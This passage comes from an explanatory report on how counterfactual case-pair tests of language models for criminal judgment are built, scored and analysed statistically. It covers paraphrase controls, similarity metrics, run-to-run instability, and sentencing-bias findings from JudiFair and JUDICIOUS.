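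There is some evidence that training on the pairs teaches models a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on them, the models got about 99 percent of held-out cases right, but only about half of the cases in the evidence-removal set, no better than guessing. One possible cause is that the models relied on stock phrases. Another is that they learned to convict unless the text includes an excuse. That rule works on the pairs but fails when evidence is missing.

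Implausible facts make the correct answer less certain. Self-defence, for example, is an unlikely reason to sell methamphetamine. A drug seller who sincerely believed an official's assurance that the sale was legal would defeat the charge under CAIL-MC's rules, but a judge might suspect that the story was false. If the model convicts, the tester can't tell whether it overlooked the defence or found it unbelievable. Stating the fact in the narrator's voice helps, but the story remains odd.

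If the model has memorised the source case, it may repeat the real verdict for both versions. It then passes a label-preserving pair, which makes it look stable, and fails a label-changing pair, which makes it look insensitive to the facts. Neither result is strong evidence of how it handles a new case.

Models often memorise legal material. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave models a multiple-choice test on what US court decisions had held. Given only the decision's citation, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the right answer out of five 74.4 percent of the time. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that models had memorised judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, especially famous ones, so its experiments use 30 recent cases.

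Testers can check both whether a model already knows a case and whether it relies on that knowledge. Kordjamshidi and colleagues checked for prior knowledge with a quiz in which the model must pick the original text of a case from among lightly reworded copies. A model that does this more often than chance, after a correction for its preferred answer positions, has probably seen the text before. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) introduced a check for reliance, in which a language model replaces every case name and citation with an invented one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. *Commit or Abstain?* used this method and found that one strong model, pplx-decider, knew many of the cases but hardly relied on that knowledge, scoring 89.4 percent with invented names and 90.1 percent with real ones. Changing the names may work less well for criminal cases, because an unusual murder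 remains recognisable from its facts.

### Why a decisive edit needs a harmless control

Every edit changes the wording as well as the fact, and models sometimes change their answers after any rewording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on 919 medical exam questions. When they swapped the patient's gender, the model's answer changed in 14.9 percent of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each original question, the answer changed in 14.1 percent of cases, a difference small enough to be chance. Without the second test, the first result could have been mistaken for clear evidence of gender bias.

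Yang and colleagues give each original case two edited versions, one with the edit of interest and, for comparison, one with a harmless rewrite that alters about as much text. They match the amount because larger rewrites change the answer more often. On one question about medical care, the answer changed 6 percent of the time when a paraphrase altered 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent of the time when it altered 60 percent. They measured how much text the edit of interest had altered, then had a language model paraphrase the original to the same extent, within half a percentage point where possible.

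This paraphrase control removed most of the effects in a medical dataset that earlier researchers had read as evidence that models are sensitive to gender and style. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests remained significant, all of them for exaggerated language and the smaller of two models. Running the identical text several times is not a substitute for this control. The edit changed the answers more than repeated runs did in 14 of 24 comparisons, but 12 of those 14 differences disappeared when the edit was compared with paraphrases instead.

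Yang and colleagues checked that real effects still show up when the control is used. They swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, and the answer changed in 87 percent of cases for one model and 96 percent for the other. They also detected a small but consistent gender bias when models guessed people's professions from biographies.

The control, a harmless rewrite of equal size, is useful for both kinds of edit. If a model gives a woman a different sentence from a man for the same theft, that is an error whatever the cause, but the control helps the tester decide whether to call it bias or general instability. When the edit changes a fact that should decide the case, a changed verdict counts as a success, so instability can make a model look better than it is. If a model drops the drug charge in 30 percent of pairs after an edit removes the seller's knowledge,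 and in 12 percent after the control, up to two-fifths of its apparent successes might have happened without the decisive edit.

For the 2-gram sale, the original sentence might be "He knows what is in the packet," and the decisive edit "He does not know that the packet holds drugs." A paraphrase such as "He is aware of what the packet contains" tests whether rewording alone changes the verdict. But it leaves out the words "does not know", which could themselves prompt an acquittal. A second control could include them, as in "He knows what is in the packet but does not know the buyer's surname." If a model also acquits in this version, it probably reacted to the phrase.

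A paraphrase is a good control only if it keeps the legal meaning. Yang and colleagues note that their paraphrases may sometimes have changed it. Such changes would raise the rate of changed answers in the control and make real effects harder to detect. So if the edited cases change the model's answers no more often than the paraphrases do, that doesn't prove the model ignores the edited fact.

### Can software tell whether an edit is harmless?

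A program that could confirm that a paraphrase kept its legal meaning would save lawyers a lot of work. Many automatic measures score how similar two sentences are in meaning. In *LEXFLIP*, Baral (2026) tested whether such measures detect a small wording change that alters the legal meaning.

LexFlip has 373 edited sentences from two Quebec statutes, on automobile insurance and highway safety. Typical edits replace *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), remove a "not", or multiply an amount by ten. The original and edited sentences share 93 percent of their words on average. For each measure, Baral compared three scores: the original sentence paired with itself, with the edited version, and with an unrelated sentence. The result is the fraction of the distance from "identical" to "unrelated" that the measure moves after the edit:

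(identical − edited) ÷ (identical − unrelated)

A measure gets 0 if it doesn't detect the edit and 1 if it rates the edited sentence as unrelated to the original.

| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Fraction moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (one French version) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Shared words | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
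| Entailment in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |

BERTScore compares the numerical representations that a language model gives to words. It was one of seven similarity measures of this general type. Their scores all changed by 0.022 to 0.039, less than a simple count of shared words did. The entailment measure did far better. It uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and applies it in both directions.

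The language model acting as judge gave the edited sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10 for preserving legal meaning. Its fraction depended heavily on its instructions, rising from 0.421 with a detailed marking scheme to 0.687 with a bare request. It also scored equivalent changes inconsistently. Turning a duty into a discretion scored 4.72, while turning a discretion into a duty scored 8.02, although both change what the law requires.

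Baral points out that no lawyers rated the edits, so the labels rest on the assumption that replacing *doit* with *peut*, for example, changes the legal meaning. That assumption is reasonable for most of the set but less certain for some subtler edits. The entailment result also needs caution, because entailment models train on many sentences that differ by a negation or a word like "may" and so may respond to the form of the edits more than their legal effect. Baral cites Yang and colleagues on why a control with harmless paraphrases is needed, but did not run one. Without it, we don't know how far the entailment score would fall after a rewording that left the law unchanged.

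A high similarity score is good evidence that an edit was small, but almost no evidence that it was harmless. Swapping "insurer" and "insured" reverses who owes what to whom, yet it moved the 13 measures in Baral's comparison by an average of only 0.035. An entailment model could reasonably flag suspicious paraphrases for a lawyer to read first, but the paraphrases it passes still need checking.

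## How are the two answers compared and scored?

The verdict is the easiest part of an answer to compare, because two verdicts either match or don't. In the pair where an edit removes the drug seller's knowledge of what he is selling, a model is right if it convicts in the original case and acquits in the edited one. It can also convict in both, acquit in both, or get both wrong by acquitting the man who knew and convicting the man who didn't. Wang and colleagues sort their results into these four outcomes, and most of the usual measures come from counting the pairs in each.

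In the table, x is the original case and x′ the edited case, f(x) and f(x′) are the model's answers, and y and y′ are the gold outcomes.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Invariance | Share of label-preserving pairs with f(x) = f(x′) |
| Change alignment, in its simplest form | Share of label-changing pairs with f(x) ≠ f(x′) |
| Pair accuracy | Share of pairs with f(x) = y and f(x′) = y′ |
| False-guilty rate | Share of unsupported charges that the model upholds |
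| False-not-guilty rate | Share of supported charges that the model rejects |

In CAIL-MC every pair has one supported and one unsupported charge, which ties three of these measures together:

pair accuracy = 1 − false-guilty rate − false-not-guilty rate + share of pairs with both answers wrong

If a model makes each kind of mistake 10 percent of the time, it is right on 90 percent of single cases. Its pair accuracy can range from 80 to 90 percent, depending on how often the two mistakes fall in the same pair.

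### Four models and 200 pairs

The gap between scores on single cases and scores on pairs can be much larger when most of the cases call for a conviction. Suppose a tester has 100 label-preserving and 100 label-changing pairs. The facts support the charge in every original case, and each label-changing edit defeats the charge, so 300 of the 400 cases call for a conviction and 100 for an acquittal. The table shows how four imaginary models would score. The scores for the coin-tossing model are expected averages.

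| Model | Single-case accuracy | Invariance | Answer changes on label-changing pairs | Pair accuracy, label-preserving | Pair accuracy, label-changing | False-guilty | False-not-guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always convicts | 75% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Acquits after any edit | 75% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33% |
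| Misses 40 decisive edits | 90% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The model that always convicts has perfect invariance, but it fails every pair in which the edit should change the verdict. The model that acquits after any edit has the same single-case accuracy, but it fails every pair in which the verdict should stay the same. A real model could acquit in the edited cases without seeing the originals if, for example, it reacted to the extra length of the edited texts. Averaging pair accuracy over all 200 pairs would give both models 50 percent, so the two kinds of pair need separate scores.

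The coin-tossing model changes its answer in half of the label-changing pairs, but only half of those changes go from guilty to not guilty. If models were ranked only by how often they changed their answers, it would beat a careful model that correctly updated its answer in 40 pairs and kept it in the rest.

The model in the last row is right in 360 of 400 cases, or 90 percent, but it gets only 60 percent of the label-changing pairs right. All 40 errors fall on the 100 cases that call for an acquittal, and its correct answers on the 300 convictions raise the average. If the tester added 600 more ordinary convictions, the model's single-case accuracy would rise to 96 percent, even though it would be no better at recognizing acquittals.

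A low false-guilty rate isn't enough by itself, because a developer can achieve it by making the model reluctant to convict anyone. Wang and colleagues checked for this using the verdict margin, which is the model's score for "charge established" minus its score for "charge not established". The model convicts when the margin is above zero. They subtracted the same constant from the margin in every case, choosing a constant that corrected as many false-guilty verdicts as their own method, which adjusts the model's weights. In one of the two models they tested, this shift overturned 17.5 percent of the correct convictions, while their method overturned 8.5 percent.

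They also score corrections pair by pair. Among the pairs in which the unmodified model convicts both times, they count how many the modified model gets right in both versions. They use the same pairs for every method, including pairs the method fails to correct, so a smaller denominator can't inflate its score.

### Comparing statutes and sentences

A list of statutes can be partly right. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the listed statutes that apply) with recall (the share of the applicable statutes that the model lists):

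F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Partial credit is a problem in a paired test because a model that ignores the edit can still earn points, and it earns more when more articles apply to the case. In the 2-gram case, the edit adds a surrender, so Article 67 applies as well as Article 347. A model that lists only Article 347 for both versions misses the change, but its answer to the edited case still has perfect precision and a recall of one-half, which gives an F1 of 0.67. If four articles applied to the original case instead of one, the same oversight would score 0.89.

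Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring general and specific provisions separately and averaging the two scores. Using F1, the model that overlooked the surrender would get 0 for general provisions and 1 for specific ones, for an average of 0.5. They also report how often the whole set is exactly right after the edit, and this model would get 0 on that measure. A tester could go further and score only the difference between the two lists. The correct list gains Article 67 but the model's list gains nothing, so its recall on the change is 0. Either way, the tester needs a rule for empty lists, because F1 is undefined when no general provision applies and the model lists none.

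Hu and colleagues compare sentences using the natural logarithm of the length in months plus one, because a few very long sentences stretch the distribution. Adding one allows for sentences of zero months. The logarithm also makes the comparison roughly proportional. An extra six months raises the value by 0.62 when it doubles a six-month sentence, but by only 0.05 when it is added to a ten-year sentence.

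Their regression gives each source document its own baseline, so it compares the versions of a document only with one another. With two versions per document, the estimated effect is simply the average difference within pairs. That average can hide a lot. If changing the defendant's gender adds six months in half of the cases and removes six in the other half, the average effect on months is zero although every sentence changed. Hu and colleagues therefore report a separate measure:

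inconsistency = Σ(w × p) ÷ Σw

p is the share of documents in which the answer changes when a given attribute changes, and w is the number of usable cases for that attribute. For a single attribute with two values, inconsistency is 1 minus invariance.

They also test whether a model is less accurate for some groups than for others, which is different from bias. In their hypothetical example, the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both groups.

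Life imprisonment and the death penalty have no length in months. The main regression by Hu and colleagues covers only fixed prison terms, so a tester who copied it would need another score for an edit that moves a case from 15 years to life.

When an edit should change the sentence, the tester can check whether the model's answer moved in the right direction and whether it falls within the legal range. For example, after the edit from 2 grams to 12, the minimum is 84 months unless something in the case allows mitigation. A model that goes from 30 months to 60 has moved in the right direction but is still 24 months below that minimum.

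### A changed answer can still be wrong

If a verdict has only two possible values and the model was right about the original case, any changed answer on a label-changing pair must be correct. With statutes, a changed answer can still be wrong, because there is one correct set and many incorrect ones.

Chen and colleagues define change alignment in two ways. In their main text, it is the share of label-changing pairs on which the model's answer changes, whatever it changes to. In their appendix, it is the average score on those pairs when answers are compared with the statutes that apply after the edit. The appendix definition matches their description of how they scored the experiment.

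The two definitions can give very different scores for the surrender pair. Suppose a model answers Article 347 for the original case and Article 348, on possession, after the surrender. It gets full marks under the main text's definition, although it has replaced a correct article with a wrong one and missed Article 67. It gets zero under the appendix's definition. A model that answers Article 347 both times gets zero under the main text's definition and, with F1 as before, half marks under the appendix's. An alignment score of 0.8 under the appendix's definition therefore doesn't mean the model updated its answer in 80 percent of the pairs that required it.

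Like change alignment, invariance has two definitions. The main text counts identical answers, so a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes. The appendix averages the scores against the unchanged label, so that model fails. For tests that add misleading instructions to a case, the appendix counts unchanged answers instead. Because both terms are ambiguous, a tester should also report pair accuracy.

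Some published scores also depend on which cases the tester leaves out. In one breakdown, Chen and colleagues average only the cases for which their system returned an answer. For edits to amounts, the system answered 14 of 18 cases, with an average score of 78 percent. Counting the four missing answers as failures would lower the average to 61 percent. Their attack success rate counts only initially correct answers, and is the share of them that become wrong when someone adds misleading text. For one type of attack, a rate of 100 percent rests on about three cases, because the system initially answered only 8.3 percent of the 36 cases correctly.

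### How often does the identical case get a different answer?

The scores described so far are based on the assumption that the edit caused any change in the answer. But a language model can give different answers to identical text, because it normally chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model should always choose the most likely word, which in theory makes its answers repeatable.

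Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same answer each time they are asked the same legal question. They used 500 disputes from US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. A language model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. The researchers asked three other models which party should win, 20 times per dispute, with the same text and a temperature of 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked each party at least once in 10.6 percent of the disputes, GPT-4o in 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 50.4 percent.

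These figures are higher than repeat-run flip rates, which measure how often two runs on the same dispute disagree. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define stability as the share of the 20 runs that give the more common answer, and call a model unstable on a dispute if even one run gives the other answer. If 14 runs favour one party and 6 the other, stability is 70 percent, and two new runs would disagree about 42 percent of the time. At 19 to 1, they would disagree a little under 10 percent of the time. Even on an evenly split dispute, two runs would disagree only half of the time, so GPT-4o's flip rate over all 500 disputes can't have been much above 21 percent. It was probably well below that, since many of its unstable disputes were just short of full stability.

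The disputes were also unusually hard. A legal expert who compared opposite answers from the same model found none of the analyses legally unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time, much as the judges had. Answers should change far less often in a case involving a clear sale of drugs. The unstable disputes also overlapped little between models. All three models were unstable on 24 disputes, compared with the 11.5 expected by chance. A tester therefore can't assume that one model's flip rate applies to another.

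Newer models can be very consistent when the law gives a clear answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 eight versions of a dispute over which state's law governs a car accident. They ran each version 25 times at a temperature of 1.0, the only setting the model allows. All 200 answers followed the law as the experiment defined it. Still, 25 correct answers out of 25 on one version are statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11 percent.

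Other recent measurements show that the amount of variation between runs still depends on the model. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade the same set of Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature 0. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Outside law, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had models judge chatbot answers, with ten runs per item at temperature 0. The flip rate was 0.13 percent for a Claude Haiku model and 5 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

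Lists of statutes probably vary more between runs than verdicts do, because they contain more items that can change. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) ran a model twice over the same court judgments to extract the legal issues and the references cited for each. Where both runs found the same issue, their references matched with an F1 of only 73.2 percent, about as low as the model's agreement with human experts. The same overlap between the lists for an original and an edited case would not be evidence that the edit had any effect.

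A model's answers can also depend on where and when it runs. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that different servers may do the arithmetic in slightly different ways. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) sent the same cases and instructions to one open model through two hosting routes and got different verdicts on 62 of 279 cases (22 percent). In one example from *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a model at temperature 0 gave the same answer in nine of ten runs, but six days later it gave the opposite answer every time. A tester who runs all the original cases one week and all the edited cases the next could easily mistake such a shift for an effect of the edits. It is safer to run both versions of each case close together, on the same service and in random order.

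The calculation below shows why the tester needs the repeat-run flip rate before blaming an edit. If a model convicts with probability p each time it sees a case, two runs on the identical text disagree with probability

2 × p × (1 − p)

If a model convicts 80 percent of the time on the same case, two independent runs will give different verdicts 32 percent of the time. An edit with no effect would therefore seem to change the verdict in about a third of such pairs, and invariance would be only 68 percent. *Jagged Judges* (2026) suggests using the model's consistency on identical repeats and other uninformative changes as a floor for judging the other tests.

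*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychological testing. The repeat-run flip rate measures test-retest reliability, which is agreement between runs of the same prompt. Invariance measures parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between versions that differ in irrelevant details. Repeated runs measure only the first kind of reliability, so they can't replace the paraphrase control described earlier.

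With enough money, the tester can run both versions many times and compare the conviction rates. Suppose the rate falls from 80 to 30 percent after an edit removes the seller's knowledge. The model has responded to the edit, but it still convicts a man who did not commit the offence in three runs out of ten. Taking the majority answer from each set of runs would score this pair as fully correct. Scoring by majority is reasonable if the court would also use the majority of many runs, but it is misleading if the court would run the model only once.

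### Could the difference be chance?

When an edit should make no difference, the direction of the changes helps to separate bias from noise. Suppose a tester swaps the defendant's gender in 100 cases and the verdict changes in 14. If the woman fares better in 7 of these and the man in 7, the model is unstable but shows no preference. If the woman fares better in 12 and the man in 2, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only 1.3 percent of the time. This figure comes from a two-sided binomial test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give such a lopsided result. The test leaves out the 86 unchanged pairs because neither defendant fared better in them. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses this test to see whether typing errors and similar noise push a model's decisions one way.

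The same test can compare a decisive edit with its control, a harmless rewrite of the same size. For each case, the tester records whether each of the two changes altered the verdict. The test uses only the cases where exactly one of them did.

Pairing the cases makes small effects on sentence length much easier to detect. Suppose a test uses 100 pairs, and sentences typically vary by 30 months from case to case, but the difference within a pair typically varies by only 6 months. The standard error, which is the typical error in an estimate due to chance in sampling, is then 0.6 months for the average difference. If the tester treated the original and edited cases as two unrelated groups, it would be 4.2 months. A two-month effect would be clear in the paired analysis but too small to detect in the unpaired one.

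Pairs built from the same source case are not independent. If a tester makes ten edits to each of 100 cases, an odd feature of one case can affect all ten of its results. If results from the same case have a correlation of 0.3, the usual formula divides the number of pairs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 pairs provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. JudiFair has an average of 161 versions per source document, so Hu and colleagues cluster their standard errors by document. *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering over Korean policy reports, uses the same correction, analyzes paired differences, and runs each configuration three times.

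Wang and colleagues draw 1,000 random samples from their test cases, with replacement, and recompute the scores each time to see how much they vary. In the matched set they draw whole pairs, and in the evidence-removal set they draw a source case together with all four of its versions. The resulting intervals reflect the chance involved in which cases were in the test, but not how the scores might change if the models were trained again. To compare their method with the unmodified model, they score both on the same resampled cases, and they warn against comparing methods by whether their separate intervals overlap.

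Repeated runs raise a similar issue. Posner and Saran compare GPT-5's answers with those of human judges using an exact test that suits small samples, and they count each run as one observation. But the 200 runs are spread over eight versions of a single dispute, so they are good evidence of how GPT-5 handles this accident and much weaker evidence of how it would handle others.

Testing many edits at once creates false alarms. Hu and colleagues run 96 comparisons for each model. If the model had no biases at all, about five of these would still be significant at the 5 percent level, and the chance of at least one would be above 99 percent if the tests were independent. They therefore ask how likely it is to get at least as many significant results as they found. For N tests at threshold τ, the chance of k or more is

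Σ C(N, i) × τ^i × (1 − τ)^(N − i), summed from i = k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of N. Ten or more significant results out of 96 would occur about 2 percent of the time. This assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful because they reuse the same documents and the same model. It also gives evidence that some biases exist without identifying which ones.

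To decide which results count as findings, a tester can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) applies in a study of legal document review. The tester ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than (k ÷ m) × 0.05. All results up to that rank count as findings, and on average no more than about 5 percent of them should be false. If only one of 20 edits produces a low p-value, that value must be 0.0025 or less to count, so the 12-to-2 split on gender would not be enough on its own.

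## Does the answer change when only the people or the procedure change?

Language models often change the sentence they give when only a legally irrelevant fact about the people or the procedure changes. Most average shifts are a few percent of the sentence, and the same edit can lengthen sentences in one model and shorten them in another. Most of the evidence comes from JudiFair, the Chinese fairness benchmark that Hu and colleagues released in July 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

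### From 1,100 judgments to 177,100 cases

JudiFair builds on LEEC, a collection of 15,919 Chinese judgments in which more than 40 legal experts had marked facts, such as the defendant's sex, and the sentence that states each fact. Hu and colleagues drew 1,100 judgments and tested 65 factors. Each factor has a reference value and at least one alternative, which makes 161 values in all. The published total of 177,100 equals 1,100 times 161, so it seems to include versions that the researchers later excluded.

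| | Personal characteristics | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| The crime and its parties (25 factors) | Sex, ethnicity, religion or wealth of the defendant or victim | Season, time of day, rural or urban location |
| The proceedings (40 factors) | Sex, age, religion or wealth of the judge, prosecutor or defence lawyer | Level of court, pre-trial restrictions, online broadcast, length of trial |

To make an edit, a program first looked for the marked sentence in the judgment. If it found no exact match, a language model searched for a passage with the same meaning and experts reviewed the result. The program then swapped in a standard sentence, so that "Defendant is male" became "Defendant is female". Chinese judgments rarely record facts such as the judge's religion, so Hu and colleagues wrote sentences of the same form for these facts. Because the versions differ by only a few words, added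 length can't explain a difference in the answers.

Some edits contradict the rest of the case. If the new sentence puts the crime in winter and the judgment gives a date in July, the text includes an instruction to follow the new sentence. A model that uses the July date anyway will seem unaffected by the season because it ignored the edit.

Besides the exclusions for official crimes and defendants' ages described earlier, Hu and colleagues use only victims aged 18 to 59, because Chinese sentencing rules treat crimes against children and the elderly differently. They exclude no offences when they vary the level of the court or pre-trial restrictions such as detention. This is defensible because a higher court has no reason to punish the same acts more. But higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model could infer from the edit that the text omits something serious. Hu and colleagues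 try to prevent this inference by telling the model that any sentencing factor the case doesn't mention does not exist.

### Three measures of unfairness

Inconsistency is how often the sentence changes at all, while bias is a tendency for the changes to go in one direction. In the regression on log sentences, a coefficient of 0.05 for "female" means women get sentences about 5 percent longer than men in the same cases. The 96 comparisons in the chance test are the 161 values minus the 65 reference values.

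*Imbalanced inaccuracy* uses the same regression but replaces the model's sentence with the gap, in months, between it and the real court's sentence. Hu and colleagues report significant imbalances in 14 of 15 models at temperature 0. This adds less to the bias result than it seems to, because all versions of a case share one real sentence, so an edit can only change the gap by changing the model's sentence. The models also often give sentences that are too long, since their average error is 219 percent of the real sentence and a sentence that is too short can't be wrong by more than 100 percent. An edit that lengthens the model's sentences will therefore tend to increase the error too.

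### Which edits moved the sentence?

At temperature 0, every model except LFM 40B (14 of 15) had more statistically significant biases than chance would plausibly produce. On average, 26 of the 65 factors had a significant effect at the 10 percent level, when chance would produce fewer than ten. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, had the most, with 39. Factors about the proceedings were significant about as often (40 percent of the time) as factors about the crime and its parties (39 percent).

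The next table converts the coefficients for three of the models into months, for a case in which the model would otherwise give a five-year sentence. It includes effects that are significant at the 10 percent level.

| Edit | GLM 4 | Gemini Flash 1.5 | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant is female, not male | −1.7 | +7.0 | −1.8 |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han | +1.0 | −7.2 | None detected |
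| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | −3.3 | −2.9 | −3.8 |
| Defendant is a Communist Party member, not an ordinary citizen | +1.7 | +5.3 | +1.9 |
| A high court hears the case, not a primary court | +4.4 | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Defendant faced pre-trial restrictions, not none | +3.5 | None detected | +5.4 |
| Judge has no savings, not a million yuan | +4.4 | +7.6 | +5.4 |

An extra seven months in prison because of the defendant's sex would be a serious injustice. But these effects are small compared with the models' general inaccuracy, which would be a bigger problem for a court that relied on one of them. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average.

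Hu and colleagues also list effects in months, but these are changes in the gap between the model's sentence and the real one, not changes in the model's sentence itself. Most are between one and five months, and a few exceed ten. The gap can't grow by more than the model's sentence moves, so the average change in that sentence, whether up or down, must be at least as large as these figures.

The court-level effect is one of the most consistent. In the detailed results, 11 models gave significantly longer sentences, by 2 to 10 percent, when a high court heard the case. As Hu and colleagues suggest, the models probably learned from real judgments that higher courts hand down heavier sentences. Relying on that pattern is sensible when forecasting a sentence from incomplete information, but not when deciding one.

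Wealth also has a fairly consistent effect. Eight models gave the penniless defendant a shorter sentence than the defendant with a million yuan, and only LFM 7B gave a longer one. The largest reduction was 12 percent, in Mistral NeMo.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of human courts, and give lenient treatment of women as an example. Their detailed results don't support the example. Of the nine models they list with a significant effect of the defendant's sex, six gave women *longer* sentences. The same six gave ethnic minority defendants shorter ones. It is odd for two unrelated effects to coincide like this, and anyone replicating the study should check whether the way the edits were prepared caused it.

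Their other example is household registration, the Chinese system that ties people to a home district. Research on Chinese courts has found that migrants with rural registration receive harsher sentences. But the edit in JudiFair only changes whether the defendant's registration is local or from another province. Of the four significant effects in the detailed results, two were toward longer sentences and two toward shorter ones.

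Edits to the judge's description produced some of the strangest results. LFM 7B cut its sentences by 40 percent when told the judge had no savings. Real judgments don't discuss the judge's savings, so the model had no ordinary pattern to copy. The prompt also tells the model that it is the judge and then describes the presiding judge, so a model could read the description as a character to play. These edits reveal instability, but they are weaker evidence about how a model would treat ordinary case files.

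### How much of this is noise?

The inconsistency figure combines the effect of an edit with run-to-run noise. At temperature 0, it averaged 21 percent across the 15 models. LFM 40B and DeepSeek R1-32B were above 55 percent, and the other 13 averaged 15 percent. When Hu and colleagues ran 12 of the models at temperature 1, their average inconsistency rose from 23 to 68 percent. The increase came from randomness, since the edits were the same.

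Some of the inconsistency at temperature 0 is presumably noise too, but it is hard to tell how much. Hu and colleagues ran identical queries three times in a pilot of 420 queries, mainly to check the prompt, but did not report how often the answers changed. So an inconsistency of 15 percent doesn't mean that irrelevant facts changed 15 percent of the sentences.

The bias estimates are more reliable, because random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out over a thousand cases. But they could still reflect the particular wording. JudiFair has only one phrasing for each value, so "Defendant has no savings" might shorten sentences for some reason other than poverty. Testing several phrasings of each value, or using the paraphrase control that Yang and colleagues used, would help show whether the wording matters.

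The chance test also assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is doubtful. Reusing the same cases is the lesser problem, because each comparison is made within a case, so anything peculiar to that case largely cancels out. A clearer problem is that some comparisons share a reference value. JudiFair compares a Muslim, a Buddhist and a Christian judge with the same atheist judge, so a few unusually short sentences in the atheist version would make all three look harsh. Mistral Small 3 gave sentences 5 to 9 percent longer for each of the three religious judges than for the atheist judge. The test counts this as three findings, although it may be closer to one.

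Even a little dependence between tests makes the number of false alarms vary much more. With independent tests at the 10 percent level, the number would typically vary by about 3 around an average of 10. If the results had an average correlation of just 0.05, it would vary by about 7, so a model with 15 significant results would be unremarkable.

The main finding holds despite this problem. Dependence can cluster false alarms, but it doesn't raise their average number. Chance alone should produce a p-value below 0.0005 about once for every 20 models tested, and Phi 4 and Gemini Flash 1.5 each have at least ten p-values that low. Those two models are almost certainly biased on some factors. The results for borderline models, and for borderline factors within each model, are much less certain.

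Hu and colleagues also report that more accurate models are more biased, but this result depends heavily on one model. It would be worrying if improving a model's predictions made it less fair. At temperature 0, the correlation between a model's average error and its number of biased factors is −0.70. LFM 40B had by far the largest error and the fewest biased factors, and without it the correlation weakens to −0.42, which could easily be chance with only 14 models.

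Models also appear less biased when their outputs are more random. Between temperature 0 and temperature 1, the average number of biased factors in the 12 models fell from 26 to 15. In Phi 4 it fell from 39 to 12, while inconsistency rose from 17 to 77 percent. Randomness makes effects of the same size harder to detect, so Phi 4 probably didn't become fairer. The number of significant factors therefore partly depends on how consistent a model is, and a lower number is an improvement only if the effects themselves have shrunk.

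The newest model tested in JudiFair dates from January 2025, and most are small or medium-sized. Hu and colleagues found no sign that later or larger models were fairer, but their sample covers only about a year of releases. These results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Does the charge change too?

Dai and Lin (2025), in *JUDICIOUS*, tested whether a defendant's characteristics affect the charge. They collected 5 real cases for each of 11 offences, such as theft, rape and drug trafficking, and used language models to write another 45 per offence, for a total of 550 ordinary cases. They then made 13 edited versions of each case, 7,150 in all, by adding a description of the defendant's gender, sexual orientation, age, wealth or appearance.

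They gave these to six models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, three of them specialised in law. Most of the models were so bad at predicting statutes and prison terms that Dai and Lin scored only the charge. For each characteristic, they compared how often the model named the right charge with and without the description. The difference was at most 4 percentage points in all but one comparison. This is compatible with JudiFair, because a model can convict two people of the same theft and still give one of them a longer sentence.

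Some of the small differences seem to come simply from adding text. For example, Llama2-Chinese changed more when the case described the defendant as having an average income (4.0 points) than when it described the defendant as poor (2.1) or rich (3.6). The average-income description is a rough control, so this result suggests that the effect has little to do with wealth.

The exception was Lawyer-LLaMA, whose rate of correct charges fell by 57 points when the defendant was "pretty". The model may have been lenient towards attractive people, as human courts have been according to research cited in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), or it may have stopped giving sensible answers. Dai and Lin's leniency score can't distinguish the two, because it counts an unusable answer, such as a refusal or a charge that doesn't exist, the same as a lighter charge.

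Their descriptions can also include legally relevant information. One "ugly" defendant, for example, is an extremely emaciated man with prominent bones and loose skin. In a drug trafficking case, this could suggest that he is addicted and had the drugs for his own use, so the facts might reasonably support a lighter charge.

### Tests outside China

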